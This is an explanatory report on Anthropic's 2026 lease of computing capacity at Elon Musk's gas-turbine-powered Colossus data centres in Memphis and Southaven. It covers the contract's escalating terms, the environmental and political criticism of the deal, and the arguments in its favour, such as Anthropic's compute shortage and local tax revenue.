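# Anthropic's deal to use Elon Musk's gas-powered Memphis data centres, and the criticism of it

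## The deal and the two data centres it covers

On 6 May 2026 the artificial intelligence company Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The data centre is a very large building full of specialised chips, which provide the processing capacity, known as compute, used to train AI models and run them for customers. Within weeks the deal had expanded to include Colossus 2, a second and larger site in Memphis. By October the deal could cost Anthropic as much as $120.5 billion.

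Critics object to the contract for computer time on environmental grounds because both sites have drawn at least part of their power from gas turbines whose legality is in dispute. The climate writer Ketan Joshi attacked the deal on 13 May, a week after the announcement, and others followed.

### The companies

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models used as a chatbot, as a programming assistant and inside other companies' products. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in San Francisco in 2021. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October ahead of a planned public share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. That legal form requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and against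 its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

SpaceX launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. It entered the AI business in February 2026 by absorbing xAI, a company Musk had started in 2023 to build a chatbot called Grok. xAI built both Memphis data centres and is still named as the defendant in court. SpaceX now calls its AI arm SpaceXAI. People often call the sites Musk's, which is fair shorthand. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 20 May before its share sale, Musk is the company's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and holds enough of the shares that carry ten votes each to control the outcome of shareholder votes.

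Grok and Claude compete for the same customers, so Anthropic is paying a rival.

### The two sites

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in south-west Memphis. xAI converted the building in a matter of months in 2024 and began training Grok there the same year. SpaceXAI, the landlord, reports in its announcement of the deal, *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026), that the site has more than 220,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), all made by Nvidia. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which suits them to AI. Colossus 1 has a mix of older H100 and H200 chips and newer GB200s.

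Colossus 2 is a few miles away in the Whitehaven district, close to the Mississippi state line. xAI bought a warehouse there in 2025, and Musk announced in January 2026 that the site was running. The gas plant that supplies it is across the line in Southaven, Mississippi. Colossus 2 was also meant for Grok. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, quotes SpaceX's May filing, in which the company said it was training Grok 5 there.

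The sites were notorious well before Anthropic's deal. To start them up quickly, xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits, which limit what a source of pollution may emit. Local residents and environmental groups called this illegal, xAI maintained that temporary turbines didn't need permits, and the dispute went to court.

### How the contract grew

Anthropic announced the first terms on 6 May in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It said it would get all of Colossus 1 "within the month", and that the data centre had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts (MW) of capacity. Data centres are commonly measured by the electricity they can use, and 300 MW is roughly the average consumption of a quarter of a million American homes. Anthropic gave no price or duration for the deal.

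The announcement was mostly about customers. Subscribers had been hitting Claude's usage limits, and on the same day Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance for its programming tool, Claude Code, on its paid plans and ended a peak-hours reduction on some of them. The company also listed its other compute deals. Several are far larger than Colossus 1, but Colossus 1 was already built. The Amazon deal is for 5 gigawatts (GW; a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), of which Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026. Another 5 GW, from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, would only begin to arrive in 2027.

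SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in its S-1, the prospectus a US company must file with the SEC before selling shares to the public. The version of 20 May, which Willison quotes, says that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity came online. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The title of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total over the full term. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

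In that filing, SpaceX also described access to compute "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", whereas the announcements of 6 May had named only Colossus 1. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, had described the extension to Colossus 2 in a post, the business news site Verdict reported. According to The Deep Dive, Brown said Anthropic would be adding GB200 chips there through June.

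This is why some early accounts state that Anthropic had no part in Colossus 2. That was a reasonable reading at the time, because both companies had publicly mentioned only the older site and SpaceX was training its own models at the newer one. SpaceX appeared to be keeping the newer site for itself and leasing out the older one. Some later articles repeat the claim, but it has been wrong since May 2026. The error matters because a defence of the deal that rests on conditions at Colossus 1 leaves out the Southaven gas plant.

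A little under a third of the GPUs Anthropic rented were at Colossus 2, which probably used a larger share of the electricity because its newer chips draw more power each. In a June revision of its prospectus, SpaceX gave a total of about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. The investment newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, puts about 230,000 of these at Colossus 1, which leaves about 95,000 at Colossus 2. (SpaceX's own round figure of 220,000 for Colossus 1 would leave about 105,000.) robonomics estimates about 590 MW for everything Anthropic was renting in June. Subtracting the roughly 300 MW that Anthropic gave for Colossus 1 leaves close to half the power for Colossus 2. The two power figures come from different sources and methods, so this result is only a rough guide to the proportion.

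SpaceX also had other tenants. According to the same newsletter, Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, with the full rate starting in October 2026, and a start-up called Reflection AI took a contract at $150 million a month. robonomics places Google's chips at Colossus 2 and estimates that Google and Anthropic together had about 40% of that site's 550,000 GPUs, with SpaceX keeping the rest.

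The next increase leaked at the end of September, when Reuters reported from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that the company had committed up to $84.5 billion to SpaceX over terms running to 2029. This was almost double the May total, as 龙 noted when relaying the report to Chinese readers in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. When Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October, the ceiling had risen to $120.5 billion.

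*Anthropic and SpaceX*, by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the fullest comparison of that filing with SpaceX's. Anthropic disclosed that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX's AI subsidiary between May and October. It expected to have all the capacity by December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, roughly two and a half times the June rate. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that at this rate Anthropic would not reach $120.5 billion until the second half of 2029, so either the end date has moved past May 2029 or Anthropic does not expect to spend the full amount.

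| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | Capacity | Fee per month | Total | How either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Both companies | All of Colossus 1: over 220,000 GPUs | – | – | – |
| 20 May | SpaceX | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | $1.25bn | About $45bn | 90 days' notice |
| June | SpaceX | About 325,000 GPUs at the two sites | $1.25bn | About $45bn | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
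| 29 September | Reuters | – | – | Up to $84.5bn | 90 days' notice for most of it |
| 26 October | Anthropic | Full delivery in December | About $3.1bn | Up to $120.5bn | 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The extra capacity is most likely at Colossus 2. It is almost certainly not at Colossus 1, since Anthropic had all of that site from the start. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that Musk meant to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus 2 by the end of the year. But SpaceX is also building elsewhere, and some of Anthropic's chips may be at other sites.

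The prices allow a rough estimate of how many chips the additional $1.85 billion a month buys. Google's contract works out at about $8,400 per chip per month, and Anthropic's June contract at about $3,800, presumably because so many of Anthropic's chips were older. The additional money would buy about 220,000 chips at Google's price, or about 480,000 at Anthropic's June average. On either assumption, Colossus 1, the building that gave the controversy its name, will supply less than half of the chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX once delivery is complete.

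### Who can end it, and when

Musk has said repeatedly that SpaceX may want the capacity back. In late May, Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* reported that SpaceX might take it back if compute became "super tight". On 28 May, according to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides. In another post, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, he said SpaceX had asked for the short term "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point".

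The 180 days come from the deal's notice terms. The May filing allowed either party to give notice at any time. In the June revision, which robonomics compares with the earlier text, SpaceX added that notice could come only after the first three months. Those three months plus 90 days' notice make about 180 days, which was all that either company had firmly committed to. The $45 billion was the price for the full three years, but either company could end the deal sooner.

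SpaceX had a reason to stress how easily the deal could end. A company must file any contract on which its business substantially depends, and on 29 May the SEC's staff asked why SpaceX had not filed the Anthropic agreements with its prospectus. SpaceX's lawyers replied on 1 June that its business did not substantially depend on the deal. They said either side could end it on 90 days' notice, and if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to SpaceX's own models. SpaceX did not file the agreements.

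That claim of independence looks weaker now. In the third quarter of 2026, a single buyer, identified in SpaceX's accounts only as Customer B, supplied 34.5% of the company's revenue, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic, and Anthropic's own figures are consistent with that. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the amended S-1 of 2 November, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had taken delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter. It did not name the supplier. Its total bill for compute and infrastructure that quarter was $9.9 billion.

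The October terms also delay the right to leave. Neither party can cancel before the end of two initial periods, one in January 2027 and the other in March. With the 90 days' notice, the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Until then, Musk cannot use the notice clause to take the capacity back, even if supply tightens, and Anthropic cannot use it to leave because of the turbines.

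Anthropic may well want to leave the deal because of its cost. It told investors in the amended filing that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute bought on multi-year contracts, and that it plans to replace short-term compute with multi-year contracts as its own dedicated facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX capacity first. The assumption is sensible and has some support from press coverage. On 12 November, 东方财富网's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久 马斯克秒回：乐意收回所有算力* (2026) reported that Anthropic executives had told financial analysts at a meeting that the contract would not continue beyond the second quarter of 2027. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reported the same day that Musk had answered on X that SpaceX would be happy to have the compute back, but expected the opposite to happen.

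### Data centres in orbit, and another 10 gigawatts

Two possible extensions of the deal have drawn attention, and neither is a contract.

When it announced the deal on 6 May, Anthropic said it had "expressed interest" in working with SpaceX on several gigawatts of compute in orbit, meaning AI chips on satellites. SpaceXAI promoted the idea much more strongly in its own announcement, arguing that AI's need for compute is growing faster than power, land and cooling on the ground can keep up with. It said space offers almost unlimited sustainable power "with less impact on Earth", if engineers can overcome the difficulties. Neither company gave a date or a price. Orbital data centres may turn out to be a good idea, but they don't solve the problem of turbines burning gas in 2026.

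The second is a remark Musk made in November, about a week after the reports that Anthropic would leave. He said the company had indicated that it would most likely ask SpaceX for a further 10 GW. The Serbian news site Naslovi.net, in *Musk* (2026), reasonably called this a surprise, given what Anthropic's executives had reportedly just told analysts.

Ten gigawatts is more than thirty times the capacity of Colossus 1. It is also about six times the 1.7 GW that, according to 凤凰网, SpaceX had in operation across all its sites at the end of September. But IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reports that Musk expects the company to have at least 13 GW online by the end of 2027. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, the industry analysts Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) think this is possible, and counted 3.6 GW under construction at the start of November.

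It is unclear whether Anthropic could pay for 10 GW. In June it was paying SpaceX about $25 billion a year for each gigawatt, by robonomics' estimate. At that price 10 GW would cost $250 billion a year, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at the same pace. That revenue was up by almost half from the quarter before, and such a large order would presumably earn a discount. But the 10 GW figure comes from Musk's account of a private conversation, and he has a great deal of capacity to sell. The report of an exit in mid-2027 is also second-hand, but it agrees with what Anthropic has put in writing about replacing its short-term compute. The earliest either company could act on it is January 2027.

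## The critics' case against the deal

In *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*, published soon after Anthropic's announcement, the climate and energy writer Ketan Joshi takes it for granted that the deal was wrong. He mainly attacks the belief, common among progressives and office workers who use Claude, that Anthropic is the AI company with a conscience. Joshi used to work in the wind industry, where he says he learned that strange health beliefs about wind farms were mostly a sign of "development done wrong". He had recently written about similar fears around data centres, and he offers this piece as a kind of epilogue.

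### Joshi's argument

He begins with Colossus 1 itself, which he calls "one of the most well known ultra-polluting fossil-fuelled data centres" in the United States. Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic moves into Musk's Memphis data center*, published the day the deal was announced, that the site had already brought xAI lawsuits and a congressional investigation. More than 30 gas turbines the size of truck trailers powered the site at first, and they ran for nearly a year without pollution controls or permits.

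Joshi's own numbers, though, place Colossus 1 well below the largest polluters. He draws on an analyst's database of 1,358 operating and planned data centre projects. Using its low estimates, he counts 184 projects with a larger greenhouse gas footprint, more than 600 with a higher health cost, and more than 800, over half of the total, with worse pollution from PM2.5, the fine particles that people breathe deep into their lungs. Developers may never build many of these projects, and the main complaint about the turbines concerns a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. Still, the figures suggest that the site became infamous more for how and where xAI ran it than for how much it emits.

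Joshi also argues that many customers chose Claude because they thought it was the ethical option. A few months before the deal, a campaign called QuitGPT had urged people to give up ChatGPT, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI, and pay for Claude instead. Joshi says the historian Rutger Bregman led the campaign. OpenAI had seemed willing to work with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, while Anthropic had seemed hesitant. Joshi thinks the contrast between the two companies was "wildly exaggerated". In his view, Anthropic was happy to supply its models for violence as long as the victims were foreigners.

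He doesn't say how many people switched, but he suggests that they "probably" helped cause the shortage of computing capacity that led Anthropic to use the Memphis data centres. If he is right, people who left ChatGPT on principle added to the demand for gas-powered computing. But the shortage may have had other causes. In *Claude prompts will soon directly poison lungs in South Memphis*, the pseudonymous blogger McFoxo (2026) points to Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, which McFoxo says uses more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than competing products.

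Joshi also accuses Anthropic of secrecy. He says the company's announcement of 6 May was the first time it had disclosed anything close to meaningful about how much energy Claude uses, and where. This is slightly too strong, because the same announcement gave figures in gigawatts for several other deals, and the 300 MW it gave for Colossus 1 is the building's capacity, not the electricity Claude consumes there. But his broader point holds up, since Google, Microsoft and Meta publish formal accounts of their energy use and emissions, and Anthropic did not. Three months later, Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) found in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* that Anthropic had still not published emissions figures, a net-zero pledge or a sustainability report.

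The public may have to wait longer still for figures that cover Memphis. A California law, SB 253, was due to start applying in November 2026 to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. It requires them to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they use. Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to comply. But Anthropic rents its computing capacity, so it could choose to count the related emissions as part of its supply chain, and California didn't expect to require supply-chain figures until 2027.

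Finally, Joshi cites a July 2025 policy paper in which Anthropic asked the US government to set targets for new gas projects, alongside more solar and nuclear power.

### From the record to the motive

All of these premises are claims of fact, and all but one are reasonably well supported. The exception is the claim about why subscribers chose Claude, for which Joshi's only evidence is that the campaign existed. The premises support his title fairly well. Anthropic had asked for more gas generation and had not disclosed its emissions, so people who knew that record had little reason to be astonished when it rented a gas-powered data centre.

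Joshi goes further, writing that "Anthropic do not care" and "never cared", but nothing in his essay establishes this. Executives who cared about pollution but worried more about running out of computing capacity would have signed the same contract, and Joshi himself describes how short of capacity the company was. His claim that Anthropic's good name comes from marketing may be true, but he infers it from the gap between the company's reputation and its conduct, which could also exist because admirers assumed too much.

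Elsewhere in the essay he says, more carefully, that Anthropic mostly doesn't care about climate or air pollution "in any material way". This version is easier to defend because it concerns what the company's leaders did, and any worries they had evidently didn't stop the deal. Raimonde and Maxwell note that Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that supports removing carbon dioxide from the air. That is weak evidence of concern, given that the company also signed a contract worth tens of billions of dollars for computing that runs partly on gas.

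Joshi extends his criticism from Anthropic to the whole industry. He argues that Colossus is "the norm, not the exception", in response to Anthropic's admirers, who treat it as an ugly aberration. His main example is Stratos, a planned nine-gigawatt project in Box Elder that would run entirely on gas and, he says, dwarf xAI's sites.

Joshi also doesn't believe small remedies will work. He estimates that a new 30 MW solar plant next to Colossus 1 would replace 1.8% of the gas the site burns. Powering the whole site from solar panels without a grid connection would take roughly 7,600 to 10,200 acres of panels, compared with the 88 acres there now. The site also has one of the world's larger battery installations, with 655 megawatt-hours of storage, partly because gas generators respond too slowly to the sudden swings in demand that AI computing causes. Joshi regards this as clean-energy equipment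 being used to support fossil fuel. He concludes that the problem is the size of such projects, and that the industry will keep doing harm until it stops building them so large.

If Colossus is typical, it is harder to single out Anthropic for renting it, because any other company buying computing capacity on this scale would be doing much the same. Joshi would probably accept that, since he wants readers to stop looking for a "good one" among AI companies. But that leaves readers who cancel Claude with no better chatbot to switch to, and he doesn't recommend one.

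The most serious allegation in Joshi's essay is that xAI had just added more than 500 MW of gas turbines at Colossus 2 without permits. Joshi used it against Musk rather than Anthropic because he believed Colossus 2 was for Grok. Anthropic turned out to be a tenant there too, so his case was stronger in this respect than he knew.

### Critics with narrower complaints

Andy Masley also disliked the deal, although he usually argues the other side. He has written many essays, such as *The AI water issue is fake*, disputing claims about data centres that he considers misleading. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes his reaction: "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center".

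Masley's one-sentence objection is more telling than its length suggests because it is hard to attribute to a general dislike of data centres. He singles out Colossus as the one to avoid, whereas Joshi treats it as typical of what the industry builds. They can both be right, because Joshi's rankings compare total emissions, and xAI's record of running turbines without permits in a poor part of Memphis could be exceptional even if its emissions are not. Masley doesn't say in that sentence whether this record was what bothered him, but it is the most obvious candidate.

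Willison worried mainly about politics. He recognised that Anthropic was severely short of computing capacity, but he thought signing up with this data centre was "a really bad look" when the existence of AI data centres was a "red-hot political issue". This objection doesn't depend on how much harm the turbines do, because if voters already distrust data centres, a company that needs permission to build more has a selfish reason to avoid the most disliked one in the country. The worry gained some support in November 2026, when voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject.

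Willison also had a commercial objection. Musk had posted that SpaceX would reserve the right to take back the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic. The objection matters less because, for most of the contract's term, SpaceX can end it by giving notice, without alleging harm.

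At least one customer left Anthropic over the deal. According to the newsletter Climate Insiders, Daniel Gershenson and Enduring Planet, a lender to climate businesses, publicly cancelled Anthropic and switched to Google's Gemini. The switch did less to distance them from Musk's turbines than it probably seemed to at the time, because Google signed its own contract to rent chips from SpaceX in June. Google now pays SpaceX, as Anthropic does, though it is unclear whether Gemini runs on the rented chips.

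Climate Insiders respected the decision but didn't follow it. It complained that most people discussing the deal online were confusing the two sites. Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, which by then ran on 15 permitted turbines, while the lawsuit concerned 27 unpermitted turbines that supplied Colossus 2. That distinction was fair given what was public in mid-May, though it no longer helps Anthropic. Even then, Climate Insiders didn't think it absolved the company, which was "paying the same operator" and adding to Musk's revenue weeks before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Its writer said he was slightly heartbroken, because of all the AI companies Anthropic had "talked the loudest about responsibility".

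He kept using Claude because it was the best tool he had and because he had seen no evidence that Gemini was meaningfully cleaner, given how fast Google was building its own data centres. "There is no clean AI tool right now," he wrote. Joshi's argument about the industry supports a similar conclusion, that a reader can think the deal was wrong and still doubt that changing chatbots would help anyone in Memphis.

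McFoxo had less patience with people who kept using Claude. McFoxo wrote that some Claude fans on the social network Bluesky had happily condemned Colossus when only Grok ran there, then began to say that air pollution was complicated once Anthropic moved in. The charge of inconsistency is fair against anyone who did this, but it doesn't show which of their two opinions was wrong. Someone who looked harder at the evidence because a favourite company was involved might still have ended up closer to the truth.

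### What people in Memphis said about Anthropic

The city's mayor, Paul Young, welcomed Anthropic in a statement reported by the Memphis Flyer. He praised the guardrails in its technology and said its team had shown "genuine interest in becoming a great neighbor in Memphis, not just a tenant". Kelly criticised him in the local press, writing in *On xAI, Mayor Young is gaslighting Memphis* that if Young really thought the partnership was "unequivocally good news for Memphis", he was "badly misreading the moment". Kelly, a former public school teacher, runs a teacher licensing programme at Rhodes College in the city.

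A blogger who grew up in Memphis found the news "both infuriating and hilarious". In 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI’s First Memphis Data Center*, he recalled that xAI had polluted the city's air and broken its word to local leaders. He expected little from Anthropic because it was leasing capacity rather than taking over the building. He wrote that the site wouldn't be able to move to cleaner energy any time soon, whichever chatbot ran there. He could imagine even a new owner doing only one useful thing for the environment, which was to revive a stalled water plant.

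xAI had promised to build that plant so that Colossus 1 could cool its chips with recycled wastewater. It stopped work with the plant partly finished, and the city had never secured a binding agreement. Sarah Houston, who runs the campaign group Protect Our Aquifer, says the site takes 1.2 million gallons a day from the aquifer that supplies Memphis with drinking water, according to The New Region's *Memphis AI data center fuels pollution fight in Black neighborhood* (2026). She told the city council that finishing the plant would cost another $100 million. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* sets that sum against the contract, and finds that it is less than three days of Anthropic's payments. At the rate Anthropic expects to pay from December 2026, it is about one day's. SpaceXAI's president has told the mayor that construction could restart in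 early 2027.

This complaint is more precise than most made nationally. It concerns the building that Anthropic rents in full, and the remedy has a known price that is tiny compared with the contract. Anthropic doesn't own the plant and didn't make the promise, but paying for the remedy is probably the cheapest way for it to become the neighbour that Young described.

Most of the anger in Memphis and Southaven, however, is aimed at SpaceXAI and the officials who let it build. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) asked a federal court to make xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, halt the turbines in Southaven. Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant and says the noise keeps her children awake, told Scientific American that she isn't against AI or even Musk. Krystal Polk, whose family home faces the plant, complained that nobody from xAI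 came to the door before the company started building. The New Region reports that KeShaun Pearson, who leads Memphis Community Against Pollution, called Colossus 1 "a textbook case" of what happens when elected officials make promises about economic mobility. The article mentions Anthropic only as the company that leases the building.

The reason is probably that SpaceXAI runs the turbines and needs the permits, so it is the company that a court or regulator can order to stop. Abre' Conner, who leads the NAACP's work on environmental and climate justice, told Scientific American that the organisation wanted to make sure other technology companies didn't see xAI's approach as an option. That has some bearing on tenants, because renting data centres that were built that way is at least a partial endorsement of the approach. Anthropic's public answer came in August, when a spokesperson told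 Raimonde and Maxwell that the company was engaging with community members and city officials, including the mayor.

### Four separate objections

People who dislike the deal often run several complaints together, and a fact that answers one of them may be irrelevant to the rest.

Residents and the NAACP object that the data centres harm people nearby by polluting the air, making noise and using drinking water. How serious the harm is depends on what the turbines emit and who breathes it. Anthropic's share of the blame also depends on whether its money makes the turbines run harder than they would have for Grok or another customer. Pollution controls or a bigger grid connection could remove much of the local harm, even if the electricity still came from burning gas elsewhere.

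Joshi's chief concern is harm to the climate, which does not depend on where the turbines are, because carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever a power plant releases it. An air permit does not meet this objection, and neither would moving the turbines away from people's homes. The harm depends on how much gas Anthropic's computing burns in total, compared with what the same computing would have burned in another data centre.

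Climate Insiders objects to supporting a landlord whose critics say it broke the law. This objection would apply even if Anthropic used only the turbines with permits, and it gets stronger the more Anthropic pays each month. A court could also weaken it more than any of the other objections. If judges ultimately rule that xAI never needed permits for its temporary turbines, critics would be left with a complaint about lax rules and a company that took advantage of them.

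Joshi and Climate Insiders both accuse Anthropic of inconsistency. By November, Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) was making the same charge about gas generators that Anthropic was reportedly buying for itself. A company with no reputation for responsibility could have signed the same contract with SpaceX without facing this charge. The charge is effective against Anthropic, which sells itself partly on trust, but it is a weak environmental argument because Anthropic could fully answer it by no longer calling itself responsible, which would not make the air in Memphis any cleaner.

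## The case for the deal

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 because it was short of computing capacity. This shortage is the best-documented part of the case for the deal, and most of the other arguments build on it.

### The shortage

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the company's developer conference that it had planned for tenfold growth in a year. Revenue and usage instead grew at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, which Amodei said had caused "difficulties with compute", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. At that rate a business triples in three months, whereas at the planned rate it grows by about 80%. By the end of March, Anthropic therefore probably faced about two-thirds more demand than it had prepared for.

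Anthropic coped by rationing access to Claude. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* describes "aggressive rate caps" on developers and a shift towards charging by use. Goldman (2026) reported the next day that subscribers were complaining about both the limits and Claude's availability. On 6 May, Anthropic loosened the limits on Claude Code and considerably raised how much other companies' software could use its Opus models.

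Anthropic made these changes at once, before it had the Memphis chips, which it expected "within the month". It could do so because it knew more chips were coming, and it gave its other recent deals part of the credit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, assumes that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 by 1 June.

Colossus 1 was already built and Musk had spare chips, so Anthropic could use it sooner than almost any other capacity it had arranged. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios that the site had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Most of the capacity in Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google would arrive only after 2026. Anthropic was building data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, and Anthropic (2025) expected these to open at intervals during 2026.

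The data centre also suited Anthropic, which mainly needed to serve customers. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the lease partly to the site's mixture of chip types, which made it a poor place to train Grok, though xAI did train it there. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step, so slower chips hold up faster ones. Answering customers' questions is easier to divide among separate groups of chips.

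Without the deal, Anthropic would probably have had to ration Claude for several more months. Some customers would have waited, and others would have gone to competitors whose data centres also use fossil fuel. A critic can reasonably answer that waiting for a chatbot is a smaller harm than breathing turbine exhaust. Anthropic also had a strong financial reason to move quickly. In October, The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* reported an analysis in which every server Anthropic plugged in sooner "could be wildly profitable".

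The price suggests that Anthropic valued speed highly. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, according to Scientific American, while robonomics estimates that Anthropic was paying SpaceX about $25 million. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but Anthropic would hardly have paid so much if it had a good alternative.

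The shortage explains the May contract better than the enlarged one in October. Anthropic's revenue was still growing by almost half in a quarter, but that is about fivefold a year, far below the 80-fold rate. By October the company had also had five months to look for capacity elsewhere.

### Anthropic's answer to the pollution criticism

Anthropic doesn't appear to have directly answered the criticism of the Memphis turbines. It didn't mention turbines or air quality when it announced the deal. In discussing expansion abroad, it wrote that it was "very intentional about where we'll add capacity", and gave democratic government, supportive laws and a secure supply chain as its criteria. It also repeated a promise to cover any rise in consumers' electricity prices caused by its American data centres, but that wouldn't reduce air pollution.

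Anthropic's later statements were no more direct. Joshi says that when journalists asked about its energy use and emissions, Anthropic referred them to a blog post that he considers misleading about technology companies' climate footprint. In August it spoke of engaging with people in Memphis. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to buy its own gas generators for $3.4 billion, and the company declined to comment (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*).

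The share sale that month brought more attention to the subject but no fuller answer. Yoder (2026) reported in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* that Greenpeace had accused Anthropic of inviting ordinary investors to help throw the planet "into the climate furnace". Yoder also remarked on how little the company says about its contribution to climate change, as did Worland (2026) a day later in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*.

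Anthropic's closest thing to a reply is a statement on its policy website that it is working to broaden its energy mix with "geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies". Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), which quotes the statement, found public commitments to renewable power only in Norway and Canada.

Anthropic has legal reasons to choose its words carefully, because it is selling shares and its landlord is in court. Amodei still talked openly about the shortage, but the company has said nothing about the turbines. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it asked SpaceX for cleaner power before signing, or how much the pollution counted in the decision.

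### Jobs, taxes and grid power

SpaceX hasn't said much in public either. xAI didn't respond to questions about the turbines from the property news site Bisnow in 2025, and SpaceXAI didn't respond to repeated requests from Scientific American in 2026. But the company's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, defended the turbines as temporary in a Memphis Chamber of Commerce webinar quoted in Willison (2025). The federal government has sided with xAI in court, citing national security. Otherwise, politicians and business leaders, who talk mainly about money, have made most of the public case for the sites.

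Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, has called the company's expansion in Southaven, worth more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in the state's history. Southaven's mayor, Darren Musselwhite, said in January that it might bring local government and schools about $60 million in revenue and create over 100 jobs. Scientific American puts the city's own share in 2028 at more than $20 billion (evidently a slip for million), or nearly a quarter of the city's main budget. George Payne, a Southaven alderman, said it was "hard for any community to just say no and turn it down".

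Memphis has set aside a quarter of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, for public projects within about five miles of two of the company's sites. Companies that come to Memphis often negotiate property tax cuts of as much as 75%, but the mayor, Paul Young, says xAI didn't ask for one.

The tax revenue is a much better argument than the jobs. By the officials' figures, Southaven gets roughly one job for every $200 million invested. Anthropic's data centre project with Fluidstack should create about 800 permanent jobs for $50 billion, or about one for every $60 million. But tax revenue that adds nearly a quarter to the city's operating budget could pay for a lot of services, and residents with no connection to the data centre would benefit.

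People living beside the turbines get the same services as everyone else in the city, but more of the noise and exhaust. More than 300 people attended the state's hearing on the permanent gas plant in Southaven, and everyone who spoke opposed it. William Jerome, an alderman, says xAI has done nothing illegal, but he advises other towns to put data centres far from homes.

It is also unclear how much of this money depends on Anthropic. The investment in Southaven and the mayor's forecast came before the deal, and the city would presumably collect property tax whichever company's models ran on the chips. Anthropic's rent may help SpaceX keep expanding, which would bring in more tax and, if the new buildings also run on gas, more pollution.

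The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, has also defended Colossus 1's environmental record. In May 2025, the chamber said xAI was removing some of its turbines because a new substation now supplied the site with 150 MW from the public grid, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry*. About half of the remaining turbines would run until a second substation opened, as planned, that autumn. The chamber praised xAI's "sustainable environmental practices" and said the company was taking part in a programme that pays or asks large users to cut demand when the grid is under strain.

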